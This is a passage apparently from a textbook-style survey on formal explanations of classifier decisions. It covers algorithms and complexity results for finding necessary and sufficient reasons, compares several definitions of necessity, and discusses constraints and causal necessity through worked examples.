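Someone who wants to know the smallest change that would reverse a decision needs only the shortest necessary reasons. Darwiche and Ji give an algorithm that finds all of these without listing the longer ones. It requires a complete reason that is monotone and or-decomposable, which is the form we get from decision graphs and SDDs. The algorithm has three steps:

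1. Working from the bottom up, compute the length of the shortest clause that each part of the formula implies. A literal has length 1. At an "or", add the lengths of the parts. At an "and", take the smallest of them.
2. At every "and", drop the parts whose length is greater than the smallest.
3. Expand what is left into clauses.

(If the formula contains constants, "false" has length 0, because it implies the empty clause, and "true" has infinite length, because it implies no clause at all.)

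Adding lengths at an "or" is correct because its parts share no features, so clauses merged from different parts have no literals in common. The rule would fail without this condition. For example, x ∨ (x ∧ y) is equivalent to x, so its shortest clause has length 1, but adding the lengths of the two parts' shortest clauses gives 2.

We can run the algorithm on the college admissions classifier that Darwiche and Ji use. An applicant scored below 1450 on the SAT, has a medium grade average (GPA), and failed both the essay and the interview. The classifier rejects the application, and the complete reason is

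interview ∧ (essay ∨ (SAT ∧ GPA))

where each word stands for the applicant's own result. The first step gives these lengths:

| Part | Shortest length |
|---|---|
| SAT ∧ GPA | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| essay ∨ (SAT ∧ GPA) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| the whole formula | min(1, 2) = 1 |

At the outer "and", the interview has length 1 and the part in brackets has length 2, so the second step drops the bracketed part. This leaves only {interview}, so passing the interview is the only single change that would get the applicant in.

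The dropped part shows how the third step combines clauses. If we run the algorithm on essay ∨ (SAT ∧ GPA) alone, we keep both SAT and GPA because each has length 1. Merging each with essay gives {essay, SAT} and {essay, GPA}. These are the applicant's other two necessary reasons, which someone who could not repeat the interview would probably want to know.

In the example with z₁ and u₁, the 20 pairs joined by "or" have a combined length of 20, while z₁ and u₁ each have length 1. The algorithm avoids the unnecessary work because its second step drops the pairs before any of them are expanded.

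The algorithm also never has to check for redundant clauses, because after the second step all the clauses of any one part have the same length, so none can contain another. The number of clauses never falls as we move up the formula, because an "or" multiplies the clause counts of its parts and an "and" combines their lists. So if there are M shortest necessary reasons, no part has more than M clauses. The running time is therefore O(M·E), where E is the number of connections between the parts of the formula, which makes the algorithm output-polynomial.

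The first step is useful by itself because it gives the robustness of the decision in a single pass, however many necessary reasons there are.

### Why sufficient reasons are harder

We can easily find one sufficient reason for a tree's decision by dropping characteristics one at a time, as before. To check that the rest still guarantee the decision, we follow every branch consistent with them and see whether all the leaves we reach have the right class.

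Finding a short sufficient reason is much harder. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision made by a tree has a sufficient reason with at most k characteristics. We can check a proposed answer quickly, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

A connection with hitting sets explains the difficulty. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, show that for any collection of sets of features, there is a tree that accepts an instance exactly when its true features form one of the sets. The tree has at most about twice as many nodes as the number of sets multiplied by the number of features. For the sets {a, b} and {b, c}, it accepts two instances, one with only a and b true and one with only b and c true.

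The tree rejects the instance in which all three features are false. To guarantee this rejection, we have to keep at least one member of each set false, since otherwise the true features could form that set. The sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the collection, here {¬b} and {¬a, ¬c}. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and a fast way to find the shortest sufficient reasons for trees would also solve that problem quickly. The necessary reasons, {¬a, ¬b} and {¬b, ¬c}, are the original sets with each feature negated.

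Listing all the sufficient reasons runs into the same problem. In *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2022), de Colnet and Marquis prove that an output-polynomial method for listing sufficient reasons from decision trees would give one for listing the minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets. The construction of our tree for {a, b} and {b, c} shows why, since it works for any collection of nonempty sets. They prove the same for ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs), which are decision graphs that test yes-or-no features in the same order on every path.

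When the paper appeared, it was a long-standing open question whether an output-polynomial method for hitting sets exists. Its result is therefore evidence of difficulty but does not show that such a method is impossible. A partial remedy for trees is to write the complete reason as a CNF, which can be done quickly, and then list its prime implicants with a known method that runs in quasi-polynomial time. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function.

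It can be easier to list *all* the prime implicants of a class formula than to list only those true of one instance, which are its sufficient reasons. De Colnet and Marquis give an output-polynomial method for listing them all from decision trees, OBDDs and the Decision-DNNF circuits described earlier. The method builds the list from the lists for smaller parts of the circuit. A part never has more prime implicants than the whole, so the time spent on each part stays in proportion to the final output. However, a part can have more sufficient reasons than the whole. In one of their examples, an instance has one sufficient reason for the whole circuit but two for one of its parts. In larger circuits, a method that works through the parts could spend most of its time on candidates that don't make the final list.

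Listing every prime implicant and keeping those true of the instance doesn't solve the problem either, because there may be exponentially more prime implicants than sufficient reasons.

Necessary reasons are not always easier to find than sufficient ones. Darwiche and Ji note that a mirror image of their algorithm finds the shortest sufficient reasons if the complete reason is monotone and the parts joined by any "and" share no features. In complete reasons from decision trees and graphs, it is instead the parts joined by any "or" that share no features, which makes necessary reasons easier to find.

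### The 2022 experiment

Darwiche and Ji tested how much these differences matter in practice, using the ten learned trees and five compiled graphs mentioned earlier as benchmarks. For each of 13,963 instances, they tried to list all the sufficient reasons, all the necessary reasons, and the shortest of each kind, with a limit of 60 seconds per task.

Listing all the sufficient reasons timed out on 2,222 instances, while listing all the necessary reasons timed out on only 19. These 19 were all on decision graphs, as we might expect, since the leaf bound keeps the lists for trees short. The table shows six of the benchmarks:

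| Benchmark | Nodes | Sufficient reasons (average) | Timeouts | Necessary reasons (average) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (tree) | 726 | 2.8 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| spambase (tree) | 189 | 35.8 | 0 | 16.9 | 0 |
| fash-mnist (tree) | 6,681 | 1,851.6 | 657 | 104.8 | 0 |
| gisette (tree) | 231 | 3,288.4 | 486 | 31.8 | 0 |
| mooring (graph) | 14,468 | 145.4 | 14 | 216.3 | 1 |
| math-skills (graph) | 3,693,629 | 9.6 | 26 | 9.9 | 18 |

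The averages include only instances that finished within the time limit. On gisette, listing the sufficient reasons timed out on almost half of the 1,000 instances, so the true average is probably well above 3,288. The average of 31.8 necessary reasons covers all 1,000.

Tree size is a poor guide to the number of sufficient reasons. The tree for gisette has less than a third as many nodes as the tree for adult but more than a thousand times as many sufficient reasons per decision. For large trees, the number of necessary reasons is far below the leaf bound. The fash-mnist tree has more than 3,000 leaves, yet its decisions have only about 105 necessary reasons on average, because most of the clauses are redundant.

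Necessary reasons were not always the shorter list. On adult and mooring, they outnumbered the sufficient reasons.

Finding only the shortest necessary reasons never timed out and took less than 0.03 seconds on average on every benchmark. Finding the shortest sufficient reasons was also manageable, with 37 timeouts, although the problem is hard in the worst case. To find them, Darwiche and Ji's algorithm looks for reasons of length 0, then 1, and so on until it finds some. When two parts are joined by "and", it finds the short reasons for one part, assumes each of them in turn, and searches the other part using only the remaining length. This keeps the number of candidates small when the shortest reason is short.

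The results give a fair picture of single decision trees, because the instances for these came from real test data, and random instances were much easier. They are less informative about the decision graphs, because there was no test data for these and the researchers had to use random instances. The experiment also left out forests, which are more common in practice. Ji and Darwiche have since used their compiled random forests to list all the sufficient and necessary reasons for a decision, as well as all the shortest ways to change it.

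### Rule lists and ensembles

The methods so far require a tree or a classifier that is practical to compile. Ordyniak and colleagues study how hard it is to find explanations from the original model. They cover decision trees, two kinds of rule-based classifier, and ensembles, which combine many such models by voting. All features in these models have two values.

For any classifier that runs quickly, we can flip each feature alone, then each pair, then each set of three, and so on until the decision changes. The last set we flipped is a shortest necessary reason. With 100 features, trying all sets of up to three takes 166,750 runs of the classifier, and going up to sets of six takes more than a billion, so this method is practical only if a short necessary reason exists. There is no equally simple method for sufficient reasons, because one run cannot confirm that a set of features guarantees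 the decision. If a candidate set has three features, the other 97 can still vary in 2⁹⁷ ways.

For decision trees, we can find a shortest necessary reason in polynomial time, whatever its length. This is harder for rule-based classifiers, even though they look at least as easy to understand as trees. A *decision set* is an unordered collection of rules for one class, and it assigns the other class to any instance that no rule covers. A *decision list* puts its rules in order and uses the first one that applies.

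Suppose a decision set has two rules: accept if a ∧ b, and accept if b ∧ c. It accepts the instance in which all three features are true. To get a rejection, we must break both rules by changing either b or both a and c. The necessary reasons are therefore {b} and {a, c}, the minimal hitting sets of the rules, while the sufficient reasons are the rules themselves. The tree we built from the same two sets had these roles reversed. Finding a shortest necessary reason is now the hitting set problem, and Ordyniak and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for both decision sets and decision lists.

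In a decision set, the difficulty affects only instances that a rule covers. If no rule covers an instance, we need to make just one rule apply to change the decision. Each rule gives one candidate, which is the set of the instance's characteristics that conflict with that rule. We can list these candidates and delete the redundant ones, as we did with the leaves of a tree.

When rules can require features to be false as well as true, it may be hard to find even one necessary reason, of any length. A decision has a necessary reason only if some other instance gets a different decision. But the rules together may cover every possible instance, and finding an instance they miss is NP-hard, even if no rule has more than three conditions.

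Short rules do help if we are looking for a short necessary reason. For decision lists, Ordyniak and colleagues give an algorithm that takes time proportional to at most aᵏ times the square of the list's size, where a is the number of conditions in the longest rule and k is the largest number of features we are willing to change. The algorithm starts from a rule for a different class and changes every feature that conflicts with it. If an earlier rule still applies, the algorithm changes one more feature so that the rule no longer applies, and it tries each possible choice. It has at most a features to choose from each time and makes at most k changes, so a list with three conditions per rule and a limit of four changes needs at most 3⁴ = 81 combinations for each rule it starts from.

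Ordyniak and colleagues give strong evidence that, without the limit on rule length, the running time must grow roughly like the number of features raised to a power that increases with k, as it does when we try every set.

Ensembles are harder still. Finding a single necessary reason for a majority vote among decision trees is NP-hard, even when each tree makes at most two tests. The difficulty comes from the number of trees and the way their votes interact. If there are only a few trees, we can combine them into one by attaching a copy of the next tree to every leaf of the previous one, then labeling each final leaf with the majority vote. A shortest necessary reason for the combined tree is then quick to find. But s trees with m leaves each can produce a tree with mˢ leaves, so ten trees of depth 4, with 16 leaves each, could produce one with more than a trillion leaves.

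These are worst-case results, and real ensembles can be much easier, as the small decision graphs for the iris forest showed. But unless P = NP, no method is fast for every forest. Most of the results concern finding one explanation. Ordyniak and colleagues leave open how hard it is to count or list all the minimal explanations of a decision for the models they study.

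## Do other definitions of necessity agree with this one?

The hardness results above all use the same definition of a necessary reason. Other researchers use similar-sounding definitions that can give different answers about the same decision. The definitions differ mainly in which other instances they cover, and in whether at least one of those instances or all of them must receive a different decision.

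### Global and sceptical necessary reasons

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use the example of a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | beach | beach | beach |
| mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

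A *global necessary reason* for a class is a nonempty set of feature values that every instance in the class has, so an instance that lacks even one of them belongs to another class. The only one for the beach is {hot}. The mountain and the cinema have none, because the outings in each of these classes have no feature value in common. Admission to Luna's programme has none either, since the 12 successful applicants have no characteristic in common.

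A *sceptical necessary reason* for a single decision is a set of the instance's values for which changing all of them in any way, while keeping the other values fixed, leads to a different class. For example, a classifier picks the mountain when the day is mild and the friend likes climbing. {mild} is a sceptical reason for this decision because a hot day would lead to the beach and a freezing one to the cinema. {climbing} is another. The two values together are not a sceptical reason, because a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing also leads to the mountain.

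When every feature has two values, the minimal sceptical reasons are exactly the necessary reasons we get from prime implicates. There is then only one way to change all the members of a set, so a set is sceptical exactly when flipping it changes the decision. We showed earlier that flipping a necessary reason always changes the decision, so every necessary reason is sceptical. We also showed that any set whose flip changes the decision contains a necessary reason. A necessary reason is therefore a minimal sceptical reason, because any smaller sceptical part would contain another necessary reason, and no necessary reason contains another. Conversely, a minimal sceptical reason contains a necessary reason, which is itself sceptical, so the two are the same set.

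The classifier rejects 20 applicants, and each differs from Luna on a different set of features, so Luna has 20 sceptical reasons. The four minimal ones are her necessary reasons.

### Why a guaranteed answer may not exist

With more than two values, the definitions come apart. Suppose the day is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the classifier picks the cinema. These are all the possible changes:

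| Values changed | New decisions |
|---|---|
| freezing | beach if hot, cinema if mild |
| reading | mountain if skiing, cinema if climbing |
| both | beach if hot; mountain if mild and climbing; cinema if mild and skiing |

Each row includes a change that still leads to the cinema, so this decision has no sceptical reason. But neither value guarantees the cinema without the other, so the complete reason is freezing ∧ reading, and the necessary reasons are {freezing} and {reading}. (Amgoud and Cooper list a change to hot as the only contrastive explanation here, but a change to skiing also meets their definition.)

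Amgoud and Cooper prove that this problem is unavoidable. They state nine axioms, which are properties one might want from any method that explains how a decision could have been different. Three of them conflict:

- *Success*: the method gives at least one explanation for every decision.
- *Feasibility*: each explanation is part of the instance.
- *Sceptical Validity*: every way of changing exactly the values in the explanation changes the decision.

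The cinema example already proves the conflict, but Amgoud and Cooper use a smaller one. Feature A has the values 0 and 1, feature B has the values 0, 1 and 2, and the classifier accepts only the instance with A = 0 and B = 1. It rejects the instance in which both are 0. That instance stays rejected if only A changes or if both features change. If only B changes, it is accepted when the new value is 1 but not when it is 2. So no part of the instance satisfies Sceptical Validity.

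Every method that the axioms cover has to violate at least one of them. Sceptical reasons violate Success, and prime implicates of the complete reason violate Sceptical Validity. Most programs that produce counterfactuals violate Feasibility, because they name new values, such as "hot", instead of values the instance already has. (Amgoud and Cooper call these new values "sufficient reasons", but we use the term differently.) Ji and Darwiche's general necessary reasons avoid the conflict by using sets of values, which the axioms do not cover. In this example, the sets are "mild or freezing" and "climbing or reading".

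Another theorem explains why a local method cannot give everyone in a class the same explanation. For example, a mild day with skiing and a freezing day with climbing both lead to the cinema but have no value in common, so no nonempty explanation can be part of both.

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons without Sceptical Validity "are of no use to a human user" because they guarantee only that some change works. That goes too far, since we still learn from {freezing} that a different temperature could change the plan by itself, and we only have to try two others to find out which. Requiring certainty can also hide features that matter. Lara's only minimal sceptical reason is {diabetes}, although some changes to her weight and blood type would also alter her diagnosis.

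Checking certainty can also take a lot of computation. When features have two values, a single run of the classifier shows whether a set is a sceptical reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that with more values, the problem is co-NP-complete for classifiers given as formulas. If a set has ten features with ten values each, there are 9¹⁰ ways to change all ten, or about 3.5 billion.

### Conditions that a whole class must meet

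Amgoud and Cooper's global reasons can only list values that the whole class shares. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, also allow statements that two features have equal or different values. They consider only yes-or-no features and join the statements with "and". The resulting condition is a global necessary reason if every instance in the class satisfies it. For example, if a classifier accepts an instance exactly when its two features are equal, the accepted instances share no value, but they all satisfy "the two features are equal".

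This language still leaves out "or", except in the limited form that equality provides. Calautti and colleagues exclude it because a condition with unrestricted "or" could list every instance in the class, which nobody could read. In Luna's programme, everyone admitted passed the exam or has good grades, and the other five prime implicates of Δ also hold for all of them, but this language cannot express any of these six conditions. Among the 12 successful applicants, no feature always has the same value, and no two features always agree or always differ. The only global necessary reason in this language is therefore the empty condition, which every applicant satisfies.

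Prime implicates of the class formula are a useful compromise because they are short clauses that hold for the whole class. All of Luna's necessary reasons except {r} are such clauses.

Calautti and colleagues determine how hard it is to check whether a condition is a global necessary reason, and whether it is the strongest one:

| Classifier | Is it a global necessary reason? | Is it the strongest? |
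|---|---|---|
| perceptron (a single neuron) | in L | in L |
| decision tree | in L | in L |
| binary decision diagram | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| multilayer perceptron | co-NP-complete | Dᴾ-complete |

Problems in L and NL need very little memory, and fast algorithms exist for all of them. No known method is fast for every multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network. We can disprove a proposed condition by finding one instance in the class that violates it, but proving it means ruling out all such instances. Problems in the complexity class Dᴾ combine a question about ruling out instances with one about whether certain instances exist.

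Finding the strongest condition takes few checks, because the number of basic statements grows with the square of the number of features. Luna's five features give 30 statements, two for each feature (true or false) and two for each of the ten pairs (equal or different). We test each statement against the whole class and join those that always hold. Each test may be slow for neural networks, and the paper contains no experiments that measure this.

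Calautti and colleagues point out that Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use "global necessary reason" differently, for a feature whose change alters the decision for every instance. Passing the exam is globally necessary for admission to Greg's programme in Calautti and colleagues' sense, because the classifier admits nobody who failed. It is not necessary in Bassan, Amir and Katz's sense, because a first-time applicant with poor grades and no work experience is rejected whether or not they pass.

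### Necessary features and relevant features

A necessary feature is one that appears in every sufficient reason, and one flip is enough to test a feature with two values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extend the test to features with more values: a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone to some other value changes the decision. Testing a feature with d values therefore takes at most d − 1 further runs of the classifier. For the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, temperature and activity are both necessary features, although neither value is a sceptical reason. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also show how to find all the necessary features for a decision tree in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of features, even when some features are numeric.

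It is harder to tell whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one sufficient reason, than whether it is necessary. We have to find a set of features that guarantees the decision but stops doing so when we remove that feature, and there may be exponentially many sets to try. Relevancy is easy to decide for decision trees. Huang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for decision graphs that never repeat a test on a path, and for monotone classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class, even though necessity is easy to decide for both.

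Their experiments timed only relevancy queries. On 11 sentential decision diagrams with 183 to 513 features, a query took between 0.5 and 23 seconds on average, and the slowest took almost 16 minutes. For each diagram, at least 85% of the features they picked at random were relevant, so relevancy alone did not narrow the explanation much.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that a feature is necessary for at least one instance exactly when it is relevant for at least one instance. They call such features useful, and score each feature by the number of instances for which it is necessary. In Luna's programme, passing or failing the exam is necessary for the decisions about 16 of the 32 possible applicants, hometown for 12, and each of the other three features for 8.

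They computed these scores for decision trees trained on data about Californian housing, bicycle rentals and incomes, and compared the rankings with those from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into numerical contributions from each feature. On average, the two rankings shared between 2.7 and 3 of their top three features. The top feature was the same for housing and bicycles but never for incomes. The comparison shows that the score is a plausible measure of importance for a whole model, but it does not test whether necessary features explain single decisions well. Capdevielle and Cifuentes warn that the condition may be too strong for this purpose; Robin's admission, for example, has no necessary feature.

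### Necessity as a probability

The usefulness score gives every combination of values the same weight, however rare it is among real applicants. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, instead start from a probability distribution over instances. For a condition c and a decision y, the probability of necessity is

P(c is true | the decision is y)

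The probability of necessity is the share of instances with a given decision that meet a condition. A global necessary reason scores 100%, and a condition that most of the class meets scores nearly as high. The probability of sufficiency is the share of instances meeting the condition that get the decision.

If all 32 applicants are equally likely, the definitions rank Luna's exam pass and her hometown differently:

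| | Passed the exam | Rich hometown |
|---|---|---|
| Forms a necessary reason for Luna by itself | no | yes |
| Global necessary reason for admission | no | no |
| Applicants for whom the feature is necessary | 16 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Probability of necessity for admission | 83% | 75% |

The exam matters more in the programme as a whole, but Luna could get in without passing it because she had good grades and work experience. The probabilities also depend on the chosen distribution. If we vary only Luna's hometown, the classifier admits her only when the hometown is rich, so the probability of necessity for a rich hometown rises to 100%. If we vary only her exam result, the classifier admits her whether she passes or fails, and the probability for passing falls to 50%. Watson and colleagues regard the freedom to choose a distribution as an advantage, but it makes a figure for necessity hard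 to interpret unless we know which instances it covers.

### When a violation describes an impossible instance

A common objection to necessary reasons is that violating one can produce an impossible instance. Suppose features A and B always have the same value, perhaps because they record the same fact, and the class formula is A ∧ B. When both are true, the necessary reasons are {A} and {B}. But violating only one of them produces an impossible instance, in which A and B differ.

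Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, answer this objection for sufficient reasons by building the constraint into the class formula. If K is a formula that is true of exactly the possible instances, they replace Δ with

K → Δ

which is true of every instance that is in the class or impossible. A sufficient reason then has to guarantee the decision only among possible instances. In one of their examples, doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together. The reason "A and not B" then shortens to "A", because anyone who takes A is certain not to take B.

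The same replacement works for necessary reasons, although Gorji and Rubin leave complete reasons to later work. In our example, K → Δ is false only when A and B are both false, so it is equivalent to A ∨ B. This formula is also the complete reason and its own only prime implicate. The necessary reasons {A} and {B} therefore become a single necessary reason, {A, B}, and violating it gives the only other possible instance. The sufficient reason {A, B} becomes two sufficient reasons, {A} and {B}.

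With two-valued features, violating a necessary reason for K → Δ always makes that formula false. The new instance is therefore possible and in a different class, as the objection required. Constraints can only make necessary reasons longer or remove them. If changing every characteristic in a set removes the guarantee among possible instances, it also removes the guarantee among all instances, so the set contains one of the original necessary reasons.

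K ∧ Δ, which may seem a more natural choice, treats impossible instances as rejected. Gorji and Rubin show that this gives the longest sufficient reasons of all. It also causes a problem when several yes-or-no features represent one feature with more values, such as "hot", "mild" and "freezing", exactly one of which is true. Flipping just one of them always produces an impossible instance. If that counts as a rejection, each of them is a necessary reason by itself, whatever the classifier does.

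With K → Δ, this way of representing values gives a more informative result. For the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the necessary reasons are now:

| Necessary reason | Outing after the change | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| {freezing, not hot} | hot, reading | beach |
| {reading, not skiing} | freezing, skiing | mountain |
| {freezing, not mild, reading, not climbing} | mild, climbing | mountain |

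Each reason determines the new values, and each change is certain to alter the decision. This does not contradict Amgoud and Cooper's theorem, because "not hot" now counts as part of the instance. However, a feature with many values can produce a long list.

Constraints can also increase the number of sufficient reasons, even as they shorten some of them. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise wins for X in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). For one winning board, they found eight sufficient reasons without constraints, 11 after ruling out squares that contain both symbols, and 46 after adding the rule that players take turns. One of these 46 consists only of three particular squares being empty and a fourth containing an O. Given the rules, this guarantees that X has won, even though the reason includes no X.

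A more serious drawback is that the replacement can hide bias. When A and B always agree, K → Δ is equivalent to A ∨ B whether the classifier uses both features, only A or only B. Gorji and Rubin intend this, because they want explanations not to depend on what a classifier does with impossible instances. But if A is a protected feature and B is not, a classifier that uses only A has the necessary reason {A} without the constraint and {A, B} with it, so it passes our test for bias once we add the constraint. The parental-leave example from Cooper and Bousdira raises the same difficulty. An auditor should therefore compute the reasons without the constraint as well.

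### Necessary for the model or in the world?

Even when every violation is possible, people may be unable to make the change that a necessary reason describes. Suppose a first-time applicant to Luna's programme passed the exam but has poor grades, no work experience and a hometown that is not rich. The classifier rejects the application, and {no work experience} is one of the necessary reasons. The applicant works for a year and reapplies. But they are no longer a first-time applicant, so the requirement f ∨ r fails and the classifier rejects them again.

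The necessary reason was correct. A first-time applicant with work experience and otherwise the same characteristics would get in, and such applicants exist, so adding a constraint would not remove the reason. But a constraint only describes which instances are possible. It doesn't describe how a person gets from one to another, which depends on what else changes when they gain work experience.

Causal definitions of necessity are meant to account for this. Watson and colleagues cite Judea Pearl's definition, in which the probability that x was a necessary cause of y is the probability that y would not have happened without x, given that both did happen. Calculating this probability requires assumptions about how the world works, and a class formula does not contain them.

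Logical and causal necessity also follow different rules. In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. The outing classifier picks the beach only on hot days, so if it picked the beach, we can infer that the day is hot, but picking the beach did not cause the heat.

Watson and colleagues reject the view of Galhotra and colleagues (2021) that non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency are "incorrect and misleading". They are right to do so, as long as we distinguish a classifier's output from the thing it is meant to predict. A classifier computes its output from its inputs, so changing an input can cause the output to change. Necessary reasons describe this dependence exactly, but they do not describe the thing being predicted. Deleting diabetes from Lara's record and leaving the rest alone would certainly change the answer to "no", but it would not improve her health.
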